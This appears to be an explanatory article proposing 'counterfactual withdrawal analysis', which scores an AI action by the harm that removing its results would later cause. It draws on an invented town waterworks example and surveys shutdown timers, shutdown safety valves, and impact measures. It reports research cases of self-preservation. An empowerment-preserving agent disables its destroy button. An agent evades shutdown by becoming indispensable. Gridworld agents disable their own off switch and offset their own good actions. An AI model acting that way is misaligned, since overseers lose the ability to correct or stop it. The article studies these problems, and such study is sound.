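# Counterfactual withdrawal analysis: scoring an AI's actions by the harm their later removal would cause

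## How an action can pass a safety check and still leave people worse off later

Counterfactual withdrawal analysis is a proposed way to judge an AI system's actions by what would happen if their results later disappeared. An analyst takes something the AI has built or taken over, simulates its sudden removal at several future dates, and counts the losses against the action that created it. It belongs to a branch of AI safety research in which engineers test an AI's actions in a simulation before allowing them in the world. The method targets harms that arrive late, once people have lost the means to manage without the new system.

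In an invented case, a town asks an AI agent to run its water treatment plant more cheaply. The agent writes and installs a controller that doses the chlorine, sets the pumps and schedules the filter cleaning, work that six operators used to do. Before the switch, engineers simulate the next thirty days. Chlorine, cloudiness and pressure stay within the legal limits, so the engineers approve the controller, and the thirty days go as predicted. Over the following years the operators retire or move to other jobs, and the town sees no reason to replace them. The manual valves seize up and the handbook goes out of date. In the fifth year the controller fails, and nobody can run the plant by hand. If it had failed in the first month, the operators would have taken over within hours.

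None of the engineers' predictions was false, but the harm came after the period they simulated. They used a *world model*, a mathematical or learned model that predicts how the world changes after an action. Running it once produces one simulated future, called a *rollout*. Pumps break at random and demand for water varies, so engineers normally run many rollouts and look at the spread of results. These engineers stopped every rollout at day thirty, their *planning horizon*, which is the point beyond which consequences no longer count in the decision.

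A longer horizon might still have missed the problem. Suppose the engineers had simulated five years and the controller has a 1% chance each year of failing for good. The water would stay clean to the end in about 95 of 100 rollouts. The failures in the other five would look serious only if the world model also tracked the town's *fallback capacity*, meaning the skills, equipment, stocks and institutions that let people manage without the controller. Even then, the average over all the rollouts might favour the savings.

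The engineers also need a *baseline*, the alternative future against which they measure the effects of an action. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) sets out the usual choices. The simplest is the starting state of the world, but this penalises the agent for changes it did not cause, such as the ordinary ageing of the pumps. An inaction baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had never acted. A stepwise version compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, so the agent is not penalised repeatedly for the same action and receives no penalty for doing nothing. Over thirty days, the controller does well against all of these baselines because the water is as clean as it would have been anyway and costs less.

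### Guaranteed safe AI and the appeal of short horizons

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the most ambitious plan for checks of this kind. The plan has three components: a world model that describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states mathematically which effects are acceptable, and a verifier. The verifier must prove that the AI meets the specification relative to the world model, or at least give a sound bound on the probability that it fails to. The AI's outputs reach the world only after the verifier has approved them.

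They argue against relying on tests alone partly because people change in response to a system that works. A self-driving car may cover a million miles without trouble, but that record no longer shows that the car is safe if human drivers get used to such cars and become more aggressive around them. The town's operators left for a similar reason.

Under the definition, the world model should cover all potential future effects "relevant to the safety specification". If the specification requires safe water for thirty days, the state of the workforce in year five is not relevant, and a verifier can correctly certify the controller without considering it. The framework also allows longer time horizons, and whoever writes the specification chooses which one to use.

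It makes sense for a safety check to cover only a short period, because there is less to verify and less time for the world model to be wrong. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ that the specification will hold in reality. With an illustrative ε of one in a thousand per day, that lower bound is about 97% over thirty days but about 16% over five years. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest deploying an AI for a finite period, after which it must pass verification again or give way to a safe mode.

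They also want specifications that an AI can satisfy completely, because an objective with no upper limit always rewards pushing further. In related work, David Dalrymple proposes asking powerful AI for the absence of catastrophe and perhaps a few bounded jobs, such as supplying clean water.

Requiring renewal at fixed intervals does not protect the town, though. The controller could pass sixty monthly checks in a row because the forecast for the next thirty days is good each time. Meanwhile, every operator who leaves increases the harm that refusing to renew would cause. The expiry date was meant to give people a way out, but by the fifth year, using it would leave them with a plant that nobody can run.

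Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate part of this. They point out that nobody can safely disable a moving car's controller, so a safety-critical AI needs a trustworthy backup that can bring things to a safe state. Engineers design and maintain a car's backup along with the rest of the car, but the town's backup was six people who left because the controller worked so well.

### The shutdown timer

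Dalrymple has also described a way to build the short horizon into the agent itself. The agent gets a task lasting T steps and receives a reward between r_min and r_max at each step. At one further step, it receives zero reward if it has shut down by then, or a penalty of C × T × (r_max − r_min) if it is still running, where C is a number greater than 1 that the designer chooses. Nothing after that step counts toward the agent's total reward.

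Suppose there is some policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that is certain to shut the agent down in time. Then every optimal policy shuts down with probability at least 1 − 1/C. The proof takes a few lines:

- A policy that is certain to shut down earns at least T × r_min, however badly it does the task.
- A policy that shuts down with probability p earns at most T × r_max − (1 − p) × C × T × (r_max − r_min).
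- If p is less than 1 − 1/C, the second amount is smaller than the first, so the policy with the lower chance of shutting down cannot be optimal.

With C set at 100, an optimal agent shuts down at least 99% of the time.

Giving an agent a time limit is attractive because an agent maximising reward over an unlimited future has a strong reason to resist being switched off, since even a tiny risk of shutdown threatens an enormous amount of later reward. A robot with ten minutes to fold the laundry gains nothing from a scheme that takes a day to work. Dalrymple doesn't present the construction as new and lists several gaps in it. For instance, somebody with long-range plans could offer the robot help now in exchange for actions that serve those plans later. The guarantee also applies only to optimal policies, and training may produce something else.

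The agent's reward contains no term for the state of the world after the deadline, so the agent earns the same score whether or not people can still run the town's plant in five years. The timer removes the motive for long-range scheming but gives the agent no reason to avoid long-range damage. Dalrymple's wider design also penalizes moving the world off the path it would follow if no powerful AI acted, but if that penalty covers the same short period, it will miss later damage too.

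One commenter on the timer raised this objection with the example of a skyscraper that satisfies the task and then collapses because of a flaw no human could have detected. The commenter argued that designers would need an AI that had already learned something like human values to exclude such cases, but still thought the approach should be the default starting point. The waterworks is arguably the harder case. The skyscraper is already defective when the agent finishes, so a better inspection might in principle find the flaw. The controller has no defect on day thirty, and the damage comes from sensible decisions people make later, when they no longer need six operators.

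### When the system people depend on goes away

The controller in the example breaks down, but an AI can also be removed because a safety measure worked. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines giving an advanced AI the primary goal of being switched off, with useful work as its second choice. The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI capable enough to worry the designers can break out of it and reach a shutdown button just outside. An AI that becomes dangerous should therefore escape, press the button and stop, while a less capable one gives up on escaping and does its work.

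Conitzer then describes how this could go wrong. A very powerful AI fails to reach the button and makes itself useful for a long time. People come to depend on it, possibly to survive, and then it works out how to shut itself down.

Conitzer suggests that people might be able to go back to earlier, slightly less capable systems that never found the way out, if the damage from the shutdown is not too immediate. But the AI may have succeeded because something in the world changed, such as a widely publicised discovery, and then the earlier systems may be able to shut themselves down too. Conitzer advises choosing escape puzzles that an AI solves either at once or never. That makes a late shutdown less likely but does not reduce the loss if one happens. Going back also assumes that somebody has kept the older system working, and a town without clean water would have very little time to check.

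Governments might also remove a system on purpose. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) considers emergency shutdowns of critical infrastructure as a way to contain an AI that has escaped human control, and recommends preparing society for the harm the shutdown itself would cause. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) count human dependence among the reasons a simple off switch may not be enough. For them, the important question is whether people can, in practice, take back what they have delegated.

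Dependence can even give a well-meaning AI a reason to stay switched on. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) describes an agent whose only aim is to preserve and increase human power, meaning people's ability to reach a wide range of possible goals. In one of the paper's toy models, a person has more power with the agent's help than without it, and the agent decides whether a pause button and a destroy button work. For most settings, the agent disables the destroy button. It leaves the pause button working unless pausing or destruction is too likely, or the gap between the person's power with and without help is too large. In a numerical example where the person's power was 100 with help and 90 without, the agent left the pause button working only if the chance of the person pressing it at each opportunity was below roughly one in eleven.

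### The method and its status

Withdrawal analysis always includes removal in the check, even if nobody expects it to happen. The analyst first identifies the *built system*, which is whatever the action creates or takes over that people may come to rely on. The analyst then chooses *probe dates*, for example one month, one year and five years after installation. For each date, the analyst simulates a *removal branch*, a future in which the built system stops working and everything else reacts. The analyst adds up the losses over a *recovery window* after the probe date, compared with futures in which the system stayed or never existed, and counts them against the original action. In the town's case, the engineers see before anyone installs the controller that operators return to the controls in the one-month branch, but the town has no safe water in the five-year branch.

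As of December 2026, there appears to be no published method called counterfactual withdrawal analysis, and no published work that carries out the whole procedure under another name. Most of its parts exist in the literature, but there is no experimental evidence yet on how well they work together.

The most similar proposal comes from Heitzig and Potham. To discourage dependence, they would have the AI plan as though it had a small, constant chance of turning into an agent that acts at random, or even one that tries to minimise human power. An AI that plans for its own failure has a reason to leave people able to cope. Heitzig and Potham have not tested the idea. It also concerns the AI itself failing at random times, whereas withdrawal analysis removes what the AI leaves behind, at dates a human analyst chooses.

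Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, propose a similar formal condition. An agent could obey every shutdown order and still avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, because a sensible overseer would then never give the order. To prevent this, they require the agent to be "cautious", meaning that expected human utility if it shuts down must be at least zero, a neutral level. Their model has a single shutdown decision, but they note that the same problem can be posed again at every time step, which would amount to a long series of probe dates. If the neutral level is a town with safe water, the controller would meet the condition in the first month and fail it in the fifth year.

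Other work looks at organisations as they are now. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) treats a manual fallback as "fictional" if the firm has let the manual process decay, even if the fallback is still listed in its risk register. *When Not to Automate* (2026) scores proposed automation on four risks, including the irreversible loss of human judgement and the cost of reversing the decision later. Both would probably have flagged the waterworks if somebody had thought to check the staffing. The town discovered that removing an AI system does not restore the human capacity it displaced, which *AI Debris* (2026) calls "capability debris". *The enrichment paradox* (2026) goes further towards prediction, with a mathematical model in which dependence becomes irreversible past a threshold.

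Researchers have also started to withdraw or degrade AI help in real tasks. *Human Resilience in the AI Era* (2025) recommends temporarily removing an AI tool to see whether the work continues safely. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) makes the AI's help unreliable and measures how much of a task people can still do, how much they lose and how much they recover. In its chess test, players' performance with the AI collapsed once the advice became unreliable, but their unaided ability showed no comparable disruption. A test on today's players would miss a problem like the town's unless somebody repeated it over the years, because the town's operators would also have done well without the controller in its first month.

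## What is removed, and what the removed world is compared with

A removal branch shows how the town fares after the controller stops working. To calculate the loss, the analyst has to compare that future with another, either one in which the controller keeps working or one in which the town never installed it. The two comparisons give very different numbers.

### Three worlds and two losses

For each probe date, the analyst runs the world model forward in three versions. In the *kept world*, the town installs the controller and it keeps working. In the *removed world*, the town installs it and loses it at the probe date. In the *never-built world*, the town never installs it and relies on its six operators, or whatever it would have found instead. The kept and removed worlds are identical until the probe date, while the never-built world differs from both starting on the day of installation.

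Let K, R and N stand for the total value of the water service over the recovery window in the kept, removed and never-built worlds. The method uses two losses:

- *Gross removal loss* is K − R, or how much worse off people are than if they still had the system.
- *Net dependence loss* is N − R, counted as zero if negative, or how much worse off people are than if they had never had it.

Adding N and subtracting it again shows how the two are related:

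K − R = (K − N) + (N − R)

K − N is the benefit forgone, meaning the improvement that the system was delivering and that its removal ends. N − R is the dependence loss before negative values are set to zero. The gross loss is the sum of the two.

The town's case shows how much they can differ. The figures and formulas are illustrative, since nobody has measured such a case. Suppose a week of service is worth 100 units in the never-built world and 120 in the kept world, where the extra 20 units are mostly saved wages. Over a recovery window of 52 weeks, the totals are N = 5,200 and K = 6,240, so the benefit forgone is 1,040 at every probe date. In the removed world, service drops at once and then climbs in a straight line back to 100 rather than 120, because the operators have returned without the controller.

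| Controller stops in | Service falls to | Weeks to recover | Net dependence loss | Gross removal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week 4 | 95 | 2 | 5 | 1,045 |
| Week 52 | 60 | 20 | 400 | 1,440 |
| Week 260 | 20 | 50 | 2,000 | 3,040 |

Each net loss is the area of a triangle. At week 52, for example, service starts 40 units short and takes 20 weeks to recover, so the net loss is half of 40 × 20, or 400 units. The window has to be long enough to contain the whole triangle. A 26-week window would have included only about 1,539 of the 2,000 units lost at week 260.

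From week 4 to week 260, the net loss grows by a factor of 400, while the gross loss less than triples. At week 4, 1,040 of the 1,045 units of gross loss are the value of having a good controller. Any useful system makes K larger than N, so it incurs a gross loss even if people can return to their previous methods within an hour. An agent given a penalty equal to the gross loss could reduce the penalty by building a worse controller, or avoid it by building nothing.

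Gross loss can also rank designs in the wrong order. Suppose a better controller were worth 140 units a week and the town could lose it at week 52 without any dependence loss. Its gross loss would be 2,080, higher than the original controller's 1,440, even though the original leaves the town 400 units short.

The untruncated loss is used in the identity because a removed system can leave something useful behind. If the installers also fitted new pumps, and these kept service at 105 after the controller was removed, N − R would be −260. The net dependence loss would then be zero, and the gross loss would be 1,040 − 260 = 780.

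Courts face a similar choice when somebody breaks a contract. Open Casebook's *13 Remedies* reprints part of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law. A court can protect the injured party's "expectation interest" by putting them where they would have been if the other side had performed the contract, or their "reliance interest" by putting them where they would have been if there had been no contract. In one of its examples, a builder agrees to put up a building for $100,000, expects to spend $90,000 and has spent $60,000 when the customer backs out. The builder's expectation interest is $70,000 and the reliance interest is $60,000. The $10,000 difference is the profit the builder would have made, which corresponds to the benefit forgone.

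Courts normally award plaintiffs the value they expected from a promise, but Fuller and Perdue (1936), in *The Reliance Interest in Contract Damages*, found it odd to call this compensation, since it gives the plaintiff "something he never had". They thought people who had changed their position because of a promise had a more pressing claim than people who were merely disappointed. The town changed its position when it let its operators go. If a supplier had promised five more years of service, it might fairly owe the gross loss. Without such a promise, the net loss is the better measure of what the installation did to the town.

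The gross loss still matters to whoever decides on the removal. If an official suspected a fault in the controller and switched it off, the town would lose 1,045 units if this happened in the first month and 3,040 if it happened in the fifth year. The rise measures how much harder the shutdown decision has become.

### A floor under the sum

Adding up weekly values can hide a disaster. A net loss of 400 units might come from 20 weeks of steadily improving service, as it does at week 52, or from four weeks with no water.

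The sum can also favour the controller. By week 260, the town has gained an extra 20 units a week from the service, or 5,200 units, and it then loses 2,000. The earlier gains exceed the net loss at the other two dates too. A council that considered only this sum would install the controller even if it were certain the controller would fail in year five.

For this reason, the analyst also sets a *safety floor*, a level of service that no savings elsewhere can justify going below. Suppose the floor is 40 units, the point at which the town can no longer supply every home with safe drinking water. Removal at week 4 or week 52 never takes service that low. After removal at week 260, service starts at 20 units and gains 1.6 units a week, so it stays below the floor for twelve and a half weeks.

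### What counts as harm

Most philosophers who write about harm either use the counterfactual comparative account or argue against it. On this account, as Hanna (2015) states it in *Harm*, an event is overall harmful to someone if it leaves them worse off than they are in the closest possible world where it doesn't happen.

This account supports both baselines, but for different events. The closest world without the removal is the kept world, so the harm of the removal is the gross loss. The installation is compared with the never-built world. Because withdrawal analysis attributes the loss to the installation, the never-built world is the appropriate baseline.

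Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm*, turn the account into a formula. They compare the action an agent took, a, with a *default action*, ā, which whoever is asking about harm has to specify. For circumstances x and an observed outcome y, the harm is the expected value of

max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

where U is the utility of the person affected and y\* is the outcome that the default action would have produced in the same case. "The same case" means that the chance events in the background stay as they were. Averaging over the possible outcomes y gives the expected harm of an action before anyone takes it.

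Richens and colleagues' main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. Four in five patients survive with either, but the first treatment never kills anybody who would have lived. Half of the patients killed by the second treatment would have recovered without it, so its expected harm is 0.1. Its expected benefit is 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. Subtracting harm from benefit gives 0.3 for both treatments, which is the improvement in survival over no treatment. Richens and colleagues prove that the difference in expected utility between an action and the default always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm.

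The formula sets negative values to zero before averaging, so benefits in some rollouts don't cancel harm in others. If removing the controller leaves the town 400 units worse off than the never-built world in half of the rollouts and 400 units better off in the other half, the average difference is zero, but the average harm is 200. To calculate the average harm, the analyst has to pair the worlds so that the same droughts and broken pumps occur in each.

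Comparing with a default also keeps the analyst from blaming the controller for bad luck. Richens and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that manages an investment for Alice and could make a trade certain to add $10 to her return. A standard risk-averse assistant never makes this trade, and may shrink or cancel her investment instead, because its objective doesn't distinguish the losses it causes from ordinary market movements. An analyst who looked only at how bad the removed world was would make the same mistake, and would blame the controller for a drought that would have hit the town anyway.

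Separating harm from benefit can change a decision with little loss of benefit. In a model of the drug aripiprazole based on clinical trial data, Richens and colleagues found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one cut expected harm by 90% and the treatment effect by only 2%. Nobody has shown that dependence can be avoided with so little loss, although keeping two of the six operators employed would be an obvious thing to try in the simulation.

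Their formula gives the net dependence loss if the action is "install the controller and lose it at week 260", the default is "never install it", and utility covers only the recovery window. Restricting utility to the recovery window departs from the counterfactual account, under which harm depends on how well off people are on balance. By that account, the installation did no overall harm, because the town gained 5,200 units before it lost 2,000. Withdrawal analysis deliberately leaves the earlier gains out of the loss. One argument for doing so is that the town may have spent the savings long ago, and some of the people without water may have arrived last year. But leaving out the gains makes the net dependence loss only one part of the case for or against an installation, so the analyst should report the earlier benefits beside it.

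### When the never-built world changes too

An evaluator can estimate, though perhaps not reliably, the world in which the system was never built by watching today's staff work without it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) makes this kind of comparison for a system that gives an expert a short list of possible answers to choose from. The system causes harm when the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the list. In data from two studies with real people, the paper finds a trade-off between making the expert more accurate and avoiding this harm.

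On the day an AI is introduced, an expert working without it is a good stand-in for an expert in a world where the AI was never built. If the expert has forgotten how to work alone after five years with the AI, removing it leaves someone less skilled than the expert who would have kept practising had it never been built. An analyst who used the less skilled expert to represent both worlds would see no difference between them, and so would find no dependence on the AI.

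Even if the controller had never been built, the town might not have kept its six operators for five years, so the table compares four versions of the never-built world for a removal at week 260. The last column uses a different baseline, the 100 units a week the town had when it installed the controller.

| Year five in the never-built world | Net dependence loss | Gross removal loss | Loss against service at installation |
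|---|---|---|---|
| Operators still there, service at 100 | 2,000 | 3,040 | 2,000 |
| Operators retired anyway, service at 60 | 500 | 3,620 | 2,580 |
| Town joined a neighbour's supply, service at 110 | 2,520 | 3,040 | 2,000 |
| Town bought a rival controller that failed in the same week | 0 | 3,040 | 2,000 |

If the operators would have retired anyway and the town could not have replaced them, the removed world recovers only to 60. At 1.6 units a week this takes 25 weeks, and the net loss falls to 500. The counterfactual account supports the lower figure, since the controller did not cause the shortage. But the analyst must check that the shortage is independent of the controller. If the regional training college closed because every town had automated its plant, the controllers caused part of the decline.

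The neighbour's supply raises the charge because the controller led the town to turn down something better. Fuller and Perdue allow for this kind of loss, since their definition of the reliance interest does not exclude gains that someone missed by relying on a promise. They add that courts may have doubts about what caused the loss and whether anyone could have foreseen it. An analyst can apply the same caution by including the neighbour's supply only if there was some sign of it at the time, such as an offer before the council.

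The case of the rival controller is harder. The town has no safe water, yet the net loss is zero because the same thing would have happened without the AI agent's controller. Every supplier in a competitive market could use this defence. Philosophers call this the preemption problem. Perry (2003), in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*, gives the example of a man whose fire burns down a house at the exact moment a second fire would have reached it. Perry finds it indisputable that the man caused harm. On his view, a person suffers harm only if an event makes one of their interests worse than it was before, whatever would have happened otherwise. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a similar view.

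This historical baseline produces the last column of the table, where the rival controller makes no difference. But if the operators would have retired anyway, the baseline gives a loss of 2,580, of which 2,080 would have occurred without the controller. Perry requires the event to have caused the worsening, so an analyst would still have to subtract those 2,080 units. He also argues that courts should often set the amount of compensation by a counterfactual comparison. A reasonable compromise is to compare with the past to detect a problem that the net loss may hide, and with the never-built world to set the size of the penalty.

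Perry counts the loss of a valuable option as harm, including when somebody loses it by relying on innocent bad advice. By that reasoning, losing the ability to run the plant by hand harms the town, even if the controller never fails. The removal branch would then measure a harm that has already happened.

Immerman's *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem* defends a version of the counterfactual account modified to handle preemption. Johansson and Risberg's *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* replies that this version fails when an agent performs several actions at once. An AI agent that takes over a plant does many things at once, and dividing the loss among them is a separate problem.

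*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) replaces the default action with a *default utility*, a level of wellbeing that a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if its outcome leaves them below that level, and if taking that action rather than some alternative caused that outcome rather than a better one. The definition's test of causation is more elaborate than asking what would have happened otherwise, and it handles preemption.

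They object that measuring harm against a default action can miss real harm. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default, the formula gives a harm of zero because the doctor took the default action. The same could happen with waterworks. Once most towns use AI controllers, installing one becomes standard practice, and an analyst who takes standard practice as the default will never find a loss.

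The safety floor works much like a default utility. The town that loses the controller spends twelve and a half weeks below it, whichever of the four versions of the never-built world it is compared with. Beckers and colleagues' second condition is also worth keeping, so a breach should not count against the installation if a drought would have pushed service just as low had the controller never been installed.

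Defaults can change with people's expectations. Beckers and colleagues point out that failing to tip a waiter seems harmful in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in European countries where nobody expects one. After five years of service worth 120 units, the town's residents may consider 120 normal. If the default followed their expectations, the analyst would count nearly all of the gross loss as harm. It is safer to fix the floor before the installation and tie it to a physical need such as safe drinking water.

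Richens and colleagues reply that this rival definition sometimes gives counterintuitive results and is too hard to compute except in simple models. Beckers and colleagues accept that the problem is hard in general but expect the models people use for questions of harm to be small, which a world model of a whole town would not be. The analyst can check a floor without running the full causal test, by reading the weekly service levels in the removed and never-built worlds.

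A more basic doubt is whether the never-built world has a definite value at all. Wingårdh (2026), in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, argues that in most ordinary cases of harm it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. Peet and Pitcovski (2022), in *Counterfactuals, Indeterminacy, and Value*, trace a similar problem to chance in physics. They argue that on the standard approach to counterfactuals, the value of any event could range from terrible to excellent, and they propose avoiding this by adopting a theory that ignores untypical possibilities.

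The designers of a world model decide which possibilities it contains and how likely they are, so using one avoids the problem only by assumption. The analyst should therefore run many versions of the never-built world and report the range. For the town, "between 500 and 2,520, or zero if a rival would have failed too" is more informative than "2,000".

### Choosing what to remove

So far the analyst has removed the controller itself, but they could remove something smaller or larger. If they remove only the AI agent that wrote the controller, the controller keeps running, and the town may notice nothing until the software needs a change. Removing the agent therefore tests whether anyone else can maintain the software.

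The harm also depends on which copies of the AI are removed. If thirty towns use the same controller and it fails in one, the others can lend engineers and water tankers, but they cannot if a security flaw stops all thirty copies at once. A backup copy might restore service within the hour, but only if whatever stopped the original has not affected the backup.

Removing the supplier can take away even more, such as the remote monitoring, the spare parts and perhaps the billing system that the town bought from the same company. *AI Debris* lists vendor withdrawal among the reasons organisations stop using AI systems, along with regulation, political trouble, public backlash, serious incidents and second thoughts about cost. A ban on one product and a supplier's bankruptcy would remove very different things, so a sensible rule is to remove everything that a single plausible cause would remove.

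The analyst must also decide what the system leaves behind. Besides lost skills, *AI Debris* describes damaged trust, unsettled responsibility, distorted data, leftover procedures and lasting disadvantage for people the system treated badly. The evidence for these effects is uneven. According to the paper, any lasting effect of Amazon's discontinued hiring tool is an inference, because there is no independent account of the aftermath. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is much better documented. The tax authority used a risk-scoring algorithm from 2013 to 2019, and a parliamentary inquiry found that officials had wrongly accused about 26,000 families of fraud. In 2021, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received redress.

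Those families were worse off than they would have been without the algorithm, but withdrawing it was not the cause. N − R would include their losses, even though those losses have nothing to do with dependence. The analyst should separately record any damage that exists the day before the removal, as part of the system's ordinary effects.

### How it goes, and for how long

Sudden failure is the natural starting point because it gives people no time to prepare. An announced phase-out can be far less harmful. Suppose the town hears at week 260 that it will lose the controller in 26 weeks, and immediately starts rebuilding its manual capacity at the same 1.6 units a week. When the controller stops, the town can manage 61.6 units by hand. The net loss is about 461 instead of 2,000, and service never falls below the floor. The analyst would have to add the wages of the operators who train during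 those 26 weeks. The estimate may also be optimistic, since it is hard to practise running a plant while a controller is running it.

The amount of warning before a real removal varies widely. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns, 24 of them successful, to make organisations give up harmful algorithms. Some organisations dropped an algorithm within hours of the discovery of harm, while others took years. An organisation that expects a years-long campaign to succeed has time to rebuild its fallback capacity.

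In a partial degradation, the controller keeps running but makes more and more mistakes. This can do more damage than a complete failure because people may go on trusting the controller, as the chess test described earlier suggests. The town's removed world should therefore include a period in which the controller doses the chlorine wrongly and nobody notices.

For a temporary removal, the analyst should end the recovery window when the system returns. Suppose the controller fails at week 260 and comes back two weeks later. During those two weeks, the town loses about 157 units compared with the never-built world. For the other 50 weeks of the full window, service is worth 120 units a week rather than 100, a gain of 1,000 units. If the analyst counts the full window, the gain exceeds the loss and the net dependence loss is zero, even though the town went two weeks without safe water.

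### Whose losses count

A total for the whole town can hide large differences between people. A household at the far end of the network may have no service even when average service is worth 20 units. Some losses also show up in only one of the comparisons. The gross loss leaves out the operators who lost their jobs to the controller, because they are out of work in the kept world and, until the town rehires them, in the removed world too.

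One group's gain can also cancel another's loss. If the 400-unit loss at week 52 combined a 500-unit loss to residents with a 100-unit gain to a company selling bottled water, residents would have good reason to object to the smaller figure. Setting each group's negative values to zero before adding the groups together gives 500. The analyst then has to decide how finely to divide people, and finer divisions can raise the total but never lower it.

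Some people are better off without the system. Johnson and colleagues describe an Arkansas algorithm that decided how many hours of home care people on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, would receive. It cut many people's hours sharply, and nobody in the state could explain the cut to one recipient, who asked the state to turn the algorithm off and return to human assessment. State officials resisted, and the algorithm remained in use for three years, until a state court had ruled against it. An analyst who counted only the state's administrative costs might have found a large removal loss, even though the removal benefited many of the people receiving care.

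## What reachability-based impact measures catch and what they miss

AI safety researchers have formulas, called *impact measures*, that penalise an agent for closing off future possibilities. A town that can no longer run its waterworks by hand has lost a possibility, so these measures can sometimes flag the controller without any removal branch. Whether one does depends on what the designer counts as a possibility and on who has to be able to bring it about.

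### The formulas

In these measures, a *state* is a complete description of the modelled world at one moment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the *reachability* of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ_r^N]

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ_r is a discount factor no greater than 1. With γ_r = 0.9, a state exactly three steps away has a reachability of 0.9³, or about 0.73. A state the agent can never reach scores 0. If γ_r = 1, delay costs nothing, and R is the highest probability the agent can achieve of ever getting to y. Because of the maximum, R always describes an agent doing its best.

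The simplest penalty is 1 − R(c; b), where c is the current state and b is the baseline state. It grows with the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, but any irreversible change brings it to its maximum of 1, so breaking a hundred vases costs no more than breaking one. *Relative reachability* avoids this by averaging over every state y in the set S of all states:

RR(c; b) = (1/|S|) Σ max{0, R(b; y) − R(c; y)}

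Each term measures how much harder y is to reach than it would be from the baseline. States that are easier to reach count as zero.

*Attainable utility preservation*, which Alexander Turner and colleagues developed, uses a set Q of auxiliary goals instead of states:

AU(c; b) = (1/|Q|) Σ |V_q(b) − V_q(c)|

V_q is the largest total reward the agent could collect from a state if q were its goal, with later rewards discounted. If each goal is to reach one particular state, V_q is the reachability of that state. Because of the absolute value, the measure also penalizes the agent for becoming more able to achieve goals.

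With either measure, the agent receives its ordinary reward minus β times the penalty. The designer sets β high enough that the agent won't break a vase to save a few steps, but low enough that it will still break a few eggs to make an omelette.

### Three baselines in toy worlds

Krakovna and colleagues compared the three usual baselines (starting state, inaction and stepwise inaction) in *gridworlds*, small simulated boards that an agent crosses one square at a time. Their agent learned by trial and error over 10,000 episodes. The results below are averages over 20 runs with discounted relative reachability as the penalty.

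| Test | Unwanted behaviour | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Taking a customer's food off a conveyor belt | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Vase | Rescuing a vase from the belt, then putting it back | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Box | Pushing a box into a corner for good | Passes | Passes | Passes |

In the Sushi test, a customer is about to eat a dish, and nobody can undo the eating. A penalty with the starting state as its baseline counts this as a loss, so the agent takes the dish away. In the Vase test, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall and break. The vase breaks in the inaction baseline, so every step with an intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent returns the vase to the belt after collecting the reward. Researchers call this *offsetting*. The simplest penalty failed the Box test with all three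 baselines because it was no higher for pushing the box into the corner than for moving it elsewhere. The agent cannot restore the starting position after moving the box in any direction.

In another test, the agent could disable its own off switch. With the inaction baseline, agents using versions of relative reachability and attainable utility that penalised only losses disabled the switch, while agents using versions that also penalised gains left it alone. However, penalising gains can also stop an agent from making improvements that people want.

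The experiments compared reachability between all pairs of states and used a perfect simulator for the baselines, which Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge is not practical beyond gridworlds. Later methods still require choosing a baseline, a measure of deviation from it, and a weight for the penalty.

### Inaction rollouts

The stepwise baseline misses harm that takes time to appear. Suppose an agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt and the vase breaks two steps later. By then, the vase is on the belt in the baseline too, so it breaks in both futures and the penalty is zero. To catch such cases, the designer can run the world model forward from c and from b, with the agent doing nothing in either. These are *inaction rollouts*. Krakovna and colleagues then replace R in the penalty with a weighted average along the rollout:

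RV(c; y) = (1 − γ) Σ γ^k R(c_k; y)

Here c_k is the state k steps after c with the agent idle, and the sum starts at k = 0. The vase now breaks in only one of the two rollouts, so the measure penalizes the agent for the action that put it on the belt.

Like a removal branch, an inaction rollout counts later losses against an early action and lets other people react. However, it stops only the agent and leaves whatever the agent has built running. The town's agent finished its job when it installed the controller, so stopping the agent doesn't affect the water. The controller keeps working for the whole rollout while the operators gradually leave, and the simulation never reaches a day when the town needs them. A penalty can arise only if the designer has included the presence of trained operators in the state.

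### A bridge and a footpath

A small invented example shows how much this depends on the designer's choices. A village and its market lie on opposite banks of a river, connected by a footpath that crosses at a ford. An agent builds a bridge, the villagers stop using the footpath, and after 36 months brambles have closed it. The agent can build or remove the bridge and can close the path, but nobody can reopen the path. A state records which bank a walker is on, whether the path is open and whether the bridge is standing, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

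With γ_r = 1, the penalty is 0 if the designer counts only locations, because the agent can reach either bank with or without the bridge. If the designer counts full states, the penalty is 4/8, because the agent could reach all eight states before it built the bridge, but only the four with a closed path once the brambles have grown. If a flood now washes away the bridge, a villager can reach only one of the two banks.

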